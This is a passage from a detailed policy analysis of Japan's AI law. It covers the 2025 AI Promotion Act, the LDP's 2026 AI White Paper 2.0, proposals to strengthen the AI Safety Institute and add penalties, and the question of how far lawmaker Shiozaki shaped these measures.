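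The Act created a strategy headquarters in the cabinet. The prime minister leads it, with the Chief Cabinet Secretary and a minister for AI strategy as deputies and all other ministers as members. The headquarters drafts a basic plan for AI, which needs the cabinet's approval. It can also ask ministries, local governments and other public bodies for documents and help.

Articles 7, 13 and 16 are the important provisions for companies. Article 13 requires the government to issue guidelines that follow international norms. Under Article 16, the government studies trends in AI, analyses cases in which its misuse has violated people's rights, and uses the results to give guidance and advice to companies and others. Article 7 obliges companies that develop, offer or use AI in their business to cooperate with government measures, while universities and citizens only have to "endeavor" to cooperate.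 But the Act sets no penalty for a company that refuses, and it gives officials no power to enter the company's premises or order it to change a model.

| | February 2024 draft | AI Promotion Act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Designated developers of frontier models | All that develop, offer or use AI in business |
| Their main duties | Seven specific safety measures | General cooperation with government measures |
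| Detailed standards | Written by companies or industry bodies | Government guidelines |
| Regular reports | To the government or a body such as AISI | None |
| Investigation | Demands for information and inspections | Studies and case analysis, relying on cooperation |
| Government response | Published assessments and requests for correction | Guidance, advice and information |
| Penalties | Fines and criminal penalties, amounts undecided | None |
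| Support for AI | Research grants, training and a stronger AISI | Research, shared computing, training and education |
| New central body | None | Strategy headquarters led by the prime minister |

### The draft's influence and Shiozaki's

The LDP has since described the volunteers' draft as the foundation of the Act. The draft probably helped persuade the government that Japan needed an AI law, and three of the volunteers who wrote it then joined the official discussions. The draft and the Act also share the general aim of limiting the risks of AI while increasing its benefits. But the Act is a different kind of law, with none of the draft's special rules for frontier developers.

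The Act owes more to an older LDP proposal. It gives a legal basis to a strategy headquarters similar to the "command tower" that the party's AI team asked for in 2023. This is the best argument that Shiozaki influenced the Act, since he was the team's secretary-general that year.

The McCain Institute's profile goes further and credits him with a central role in the Act itself. This is hard to reconcile with the dates. He was at the health ministry when the volunteers presented their draft and when the party team published its 2024 white paper, and almost certainly still there when the study group held its hearings that August and September. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for science and technology policy, told the AI Strategy Council in June 2025 that the government had based the bill on the study group's interim report, according to the meeting's minutes, AI戦略会議's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025).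 Shiozaki was not a member of the study group or the council.

He could have contributed later, since he had probably left the ministry by the time the LDP would have examined the bill. The McCain Institute also lists him as a vice chairman for "Parliamentary Countermeasures", the party's work of steering bills through the Diet. If he already had that job in spring 2025, he may have helped with the bill's passage. But the main choices about the bill's contents were in the interim report, and neither the report nor its list of members connects him with those choices.

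### The argument over penalties

Habuka considers the light approach reasonable. He argues that AI mostly makes existing dangers worse and creates few entirely new ones, so the ministries that already regulate medicine, finance or transport can deal with most of them. But he doesn't think the government can leave companies to manage alone, because start-ups often lack the staff for safety work. He wants officials to keep publishing practical advice on the law, safety testing and contracts. He also criticises the study group for holding its discussions in private.

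He also warns that companies that share information may attract criticism for what they reveal, while those that refuse escape attention. The lack of penalties makes this worse, because a company that refuses faces few consequences.

Members of the upper house's cabinet committee saw a similar weakness. In a resolution of 27 May 2025, the day before the bill passed, they asked the government to consider effective measures against companies that ignore its guidance, and to find ways of dealing with foreign ones. They also asked it to consider regulating any new risks that existing laws could not handle, with stricter rules for greater dangers. Such resolutions do not bind the government.

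Foreign companies are the hardest part of the problem. The study group relied on Japanese firms' habit of obeying the law, but it acknowledged that foreign firms supplied much of the generative AI used in Japan. A foreign company with offices and large customers in Tokyo has good reason to cooperate, but one that only offers its model online has much less reason to, which was the danger in the volunteers' first scenario.

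According to Habuka, Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba told the Diet in early 2025 that the planned law would let the government start with guidance and take stronger measures if that failed. The Act provides for guidance but doesn't specify any stronger measures. It requires the government to review how the law is working and make changes if necessary. In 2026, LDP lawmakers proposed that the government consider penalties.

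## AI sovereignty and the second AI white paper, 2025 to 2026

The lawmakers who proposed penalties belonged to the LDP's AI and web3 subcommittee, and Shiozaki was its secretary-general. The subcommittee sat under the Digital Society headquarters and covered the subjects of both earlier project teams. Its chair was Masaaki Taira, who had also been Shiozaki's chair in 2023. According to *平将明議員、高市内閣下で引き続きAI・Web3の担当者に*, a news brief from the crypto exchange bitbank, Taira took the post under Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi. He also became acting head of the Digital Society headquarters and head of the party's cybersecurity headquarters, so he had more influence in the party than in 2023.

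Shiozaki's other party post, according to the McCain Institute, was vice chairman of the parliamentary affairs committee, which negotiates the Diet's timetable with other parties. He would have learned there how much time the Diet had for an AI bill, but the post gave him no say over what ministries put in the bill.

### The hearings

The subcommittee and its parent headquarters held 26 meetings between 23 October 2025 and 23 April 2026. These meetings led to the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), which lists the speakers in an annex.

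Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, spoke on 29 October 2025 about the company's origins, its idea of responsible AI, and its plans to sell products in Japan and work with Japanese firms. On 17 March 2026 the lawmakers heard from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and his colleague Shane Gu about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and Japan's prospects. They later quoted Legg's description of current AI as "only the beginning of an enormous transformation" on the first page of the white paper's argument.

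The annex does not show which lawmakers attended. Shiozaki probably helped arrange both, as with Sam Altman's session in 2023, but that is not evidence of a special relationship with either company.

The other speakers were a more varied group than in 2023. A former head of the Self-Defense Forces' joint staff discussed military AI on the same day as the head of Palantir's Japanese business. Honda's research company spoke about vehicles, and a labour economist spoke about jobs. A copyright-clearance body and a group of associations concerned about AI and voices spoke on 16 April 2026, whereas the 2023 team had heard from no artists' association. As in 2023, the lawmakers heard from no trade union or consumer group.

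### The proposal to strengthen AISI

On 26 November 2025 the lawmakers met Akiko Murakami, director of the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which was then nearly two years old. She and Cabinet Office officials discussed the institute's functions and compared it with similar institutes abroad. On 17 December the subcommittee considered a draft "urgent proposal" on strengthening AISI.

The white paper repeats the proposal's aims. The lawmakers wanted AISI to have more and better qualified staff, more officials on loan from ministries, and secure funding. They also wanted it to offer high and flexible salaries to hire technical experts from Japan and abroad, who can usually earn far more building advanced models than testing them.

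They took Britain's institute as their benchmark but did not say how large AISI should become. They also wanted the government to more than double the staff of the Cabinet Office's AI policy office.

### Shiozaki on American models

In January 2026, Shiozaki said that Japan did not want to compete directly with American foundation models such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude (Kwaak 2026, *Japan not seeking domestic AI replacement of US foundation models*). He described a future in which Japanese models trained for particular uses would complement foreign general-purpose models within a regulatory framework.

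In the 2023 white paper, Taira's team treated building on foreign models partly as a way to learn, but by 2026 Shiozaki was describing a lasting division of labour. Kwaak also calls him an architect of the LDP's AI policy, without specifying which policies were his. This description carries more weight than similar claims in profiles from his hosts because it comes from a journalist.

In June he discussed the white paper in a video interview with the newspaper Sankei. News On Japan's *AI Sovereignty Key to Japan's Future Strategy*, an English summary, credits him with a central role in compiling the paper. According to the summary, Japan should be able to make its own decisions about critical AI technology, data and infrastructure while working with other countries. It should avoid relying too heavily on foreign suppliers but accept that it can't build everything itself. The summary has no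 direct quotations and doesn't separate his views from the paper's, so the January report is better evidence of his own views.

### AI White Paper 2.0

The LDP released the paper on 19 May 2026 as part of the Digital Nippon 2026 policy package, according to MLex's *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation* (2026). The subcommittee had finished compiling it in April. The lawmakers refer to three earlier editions, so it was not the party's second AI white paper, despite the "2.0" in its title.

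The new number reflects a change of subject from the first paper, which dealt mainly with chatbots and image generators. The 2026 paper is about agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal without an instruction for each one. The lawmakers thought Japan would have to redesign its industry, public administration and laws for such systems. They organised their proposals around three changes of approach, which they called "paradigm shifts".

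### From "sovereign AI" to "AI sovereignty"

The lawmakers thought "sovereign AI" should mean more than a general-purpose model made in a government's own country, which is what governments that want it often mean. A model also needs chips, data centres, electricity, cloud services and data, and a country that owns the model can still lose access to these.

They defined AI sovereignty as keeping control, the ability to continue operating, and bargaining power across all these layers, and rejected complete self-sufficiency as "Made-in-Japan fundamentalism". They argued that in defence, critical infrastructure, public administration and advanced research, the state should make sure that it has its own systems or can switch to substitutes. Elsewhere, they thought companies should be free to use the best technology in the world.

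Bargaining power would come from things other countries need. Japan is strong in chipmaking equipment and silicon wafers, so the lawmakers wanted to protect those industries. They also wanted to turn the practical knowledge in Japanese factories, hospitals and care homes into data for robots and for the specialised local models that Shiozaki had described in January.

Self-driving cars are an example of what the lawmakers feared. In the newest systems, a single AI model handles all of the driving and improves as it collects data on the road. If Japan's systems fall behind, only the foreign models will keep improving, and Japanese carmakers could become tied to one supplier. In its slide summary of the paper, the Liberal Democratic Party gives a similar warning about the software that prepares companies' data for AI, a market that a few foreign firms are coming to dominate.

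The approach saves Japan from an expensive race it would probably lose, but it depends on judging correctly when Japan has come to rely too much on a foreign supplier. A ministry could use an American model for years without trouble and discover the problem only when the supplier changed its terms.

### From "what can AI do?" to "what can only humans do?"

The second shift mainly concerns responsibility. The lawmakers expected AI to take over much intellectual work, and wanted Japan to decide which judgments people must still take responsibility for, even where AI could make them.

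Most of the resulting proposals are about work and education. The lawmakers acknowledged that AI would put some people out of work and make wages less stable. They asked for retraining, a stronger safety net and more help from Hello Work, Japan's public employment service. They also wanted companies to hire people for defined jobs. Many Japanese firms instead hire people as general staff and move them between roles, which the lawmakers saw as an obstacle to change.

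In an international comparison of AI use in schools, Japan came 54th of 55 countries. The lawmakers asked the education ministry to train 3,000 teachers that summer and to develop at least 3,000 advanced AI researchers over five years. But they worried about "AI shallow thinking", meaning young people presenting AI's answers as their own without enough thought. They proposed using AI for drills, language lessons and school paperwork, and keeping some general education and independent inquiry free of it.

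### From "more or less regulation" to "designing trust"

The lawmakers argued that rules alone could not make AI safe. They wanted to combine rules with technical controls, such as testing and auditing models, and with better knowledge among users.

The lawmakers' most important change concerned when to consider new laws. Japan normally starts work on a new law after serious harm has shown the need for one. The lawmakers thought AI was developing too fast for this and wanted the Diet to keep reviewing binding law before such harm occurred. In 2024 the party's AI team had wanted to keep binding law to the minimum necessary, and in 2025 the government's study group had relied mostly on existing statutes.

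Cyberattacks were a large part of the reason. The lawmakers cited Anthropic's November 2025 announcement that it had stopped an espionage operation in which AI carried out most of the attack by itself. They also cited the company's April 2026 decision to withhold its Mythos model from general release because the model could find many unknown flaws in major software.

The paper has four main proposals on governance:

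- **Penalties.** The Cabinet Office should study stronger measures, "including penalties", for companies that act in bad faith and refuse its requests under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act.
- **Safety reporting.** The Cabinet Office should keep examining whether operators of AI that is particularly important as social infrastructure need to report on their safety arrangements.
- **AISI.** The Cabinet Office should strengthen the institute's staff, pay and funding, using the British institute as a benchmark.
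- **Dangerous models.** The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications should lead international talks on when to audit particularly powerful models that could threaten society, and on how to contain them if a threat arises.

The first two are requests to study a measure, and the lawmakers did not suggest the size of a fine or define bad faith. They argued for penalties on the grounds that Japan must not be worse informed in an emergency than the United States, Europe and China, which have broad powers to demand information. The volunteers who wrote the 2024 draft law had made the same point.

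The reporting proposal also comes from that draft, but it selects companies by how much society depends on their systems, which avoids the study group's objection to the draft's test of scale. Keiji Tonomura, Atsushi Okada and Naoto Ikegai, who helped write the draft, were among the seven members of the subcommittee's working group in 2026. Another member, Togo Kitajima, came from Shiozaki's old law firm, as did Tonomura.

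The main objection on behalf of industry dated from a year earlier, when the study group feared that penalties would lead cautious Japanese companies to abandon useful research. The lawmakers' proposal partly answers this, because a company that replied to the government's requests would not be penalized. It would reassure companies more if it explained how officials would tell bad faith from a slow or incomplete reply. Pressure in the Diet had mostly been for tougher enforcement, and in 2025 the upper house's cabinet committee had asked for effective measures against companies that ignored guidance.

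The proposal on dangerous models is the clearest sign that the subcommittee took severe AI risk seriously, though the lawmakers did not explain what containment would involve. The proposal is a collective position. Shiozaki helped compile the paper and presumably accepted the proposal, but his own reported remarks that year were about foreign technology and competition.

### The dispute over Japanese characters and voices

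Copyright became more urgent after people used a foreign company's video generator to make and spread clips resembling famous Japanese works. The white paper does not name the generator. Its description fits Sora 2, which OpenAI released in autumn 2025, but the lawmakers also questioned TikTok's Japanese company about another, Seedance 2.0, in February 2026.

Rights holders objected that AI companies were using their work without permission. The lawmakers accepted that this concern was growing and wrote that requests from the government or the LDP had led foreign companies to make some improvements. They also noted that few individual Japanese businesses had gone to court to enforce their rights.

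The proposals called for more pressure on AI companies and easier licensing. Where a service often produces infringing material, the Cabinet Office should ask the company to prevent similar results and explain what data it used for training, then give guidance under the AI Promotion Act. The government should also prepare model contracts, test ways of sharing payments, and study what stops rights holders from enforcing their rights.

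The lawmakers did not side entirely with the rights holders. They said that understaffed studios already benefit from generative AI and that a long conflict could weaken both the AI and content industries. They considered lawsuits and licences complementary, since licensing deals abroad had developed alongside frequent litigation.

They went slightly further on voices. They wanted ministries to publicise that using AI to imitate a performer's voice is already illegal in some cases, and to keep discussing whether a new law was needed.

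A rights holder might still be dissatisfied, because the guidance would come after a service had produced infringing clips, and a company could refuse to explain its training data without penalty. The copyright proposals therefore needed the penalties that the lawmakers had only asked the government to consider.

### What the government adopted in July 2026

The government's first basic plan for AI is dated 23 December 2025, but officials began revising it within months because the technology was changing quickly. The AI Strategy Headquarters approved the new draft without changes on 10 July 2026, according to the minutes. The draft, *人工知能基本計画（案）* (2026), contains much of the white paper's thinking but leaves out its firmest proposals on regulation.

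| White paper, May 2026 | Draft basic plan, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI sovereignty without full self-sufficiency | Adopted, including the emphasis on Japan's strengths in chips and practical data |
| Human responsibility for decisions, with retraining | Adopted in general terms |
| Training for 3,000 teachers | More training for teachers, with no number |
| Consider penalties for refusing Article 16 requests | More flexible use of Article 16 and continuous review of the Act; no mention of penalties |
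| Consider safety reporting for critical AI | No reporting requirement |
| Build up AISI, with Britain's institute as a benchmark | A "drastic" strengthening of AISI, with no British benchmark |
| Lead talks on auditing and containing dangerous models | Lead talks on governing high-performance AI; no mention of containment |
| Host an AI summit in the 2028 financial year | Host one at an early date |

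Some of the wording in the two texts is very similar. Both say AISI should make a range of things possible, from model evaluation through traceability and guardrails to sharing information in a crisis. Both also call for more public advice desks for people harmed by AI, and for companies to set up their own complaints procedures.

The white paper came out about two months before the draft plan, so officials probably drew on it. But the Cabinet Office had briefed the lawmakers on the first plan in October and December 2025 and spoke to them again in April. Some of the shared language may therefore have started with the officials. At most, the similarities show the subcommittee's influence, not which ideas were Shiozaki's.

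The lawmakers had proposed a stronger central team under the Cabinet Secretariat and a commission to review laws across ministries. The government also adopted a version of this proposal, promising in its draft plan a reform team in the Cabinet Secretariat and a reorganised council. According to the news site 日本時事新聞, the council first met on 22 October 2026 under Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara, and the AI Promotion Act was among the subjects for review.

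### State minister and the proposed penalties

By November 2026 Shiozaki had joined the government. The Cabinet Office's *List of Ministers, State Ministers and Parliamentary Vice-Ministers* names him as one of its eight state ministers, a position one rank above his old post at the health ministry.

He was still the subcommittee's secretary-general in June, so the appointment most likely came with the cabinet changes of September 2026. The LDP also changed some of its leaders that month. News On Japan's *Takaichi Retains Core LDP Team* reports that the parliamentary affairs committee got a new chairman on 16 September. Shiozaki would normally have given up his posts in that committee and the subcommittee when he joined the government.

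The Cabinet Office's list does not show how the work is divided among the state ministers, but Shiozaki's work clearly includes AI. On 27 November he spoke at a meeting of the working group preparing changes to the AI Promotion Act. He appears in a photograph with the news agency Jiji Press's report, *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), but the report does not include his remarks. Since July, Toshiharu Furukawa had replaced Kimi Onoda as the minister responsible for AI strategy.

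On 11 November the working group discussed a draft under which companies offering AI above a certain level of performance would have to take safety measures and report to the government. Officials could make recommendations and then issue orders backed by penalties, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). A week later, 日本時事新聞 reported an outline covering advanced AI that criminals could misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Penalties would apply only to companies that failed to report or disobeyed an order, and foreign companies would be included.

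Jiji Press confirmed the main direction on 27 November, when the government's AI strategy panel outlined a draft bill. The bill would strengthen the state's powers, introduce penalties and require providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyberattacks. Jiji wrote that the government apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind.

These plans go further than the white paper. The subcommittee had only asked the government to study penalties and reporting, while the November outline would make safety measures and reports compulsory for some companies. In that respect, the outline is closer to the volunteers' draft of February 2024 than to the Act the Diet passed in 2025.

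Shiozaki had a better opportunity to influence this bill than the original one because he was a state minister in the department drafting it. His presence at the working group does not show that he chose the bill's contents, and the growing number of AI-assisted cyberattacks gave the government its own reasons to act. The government plans to complete the bill soon and submit it to the Diet.
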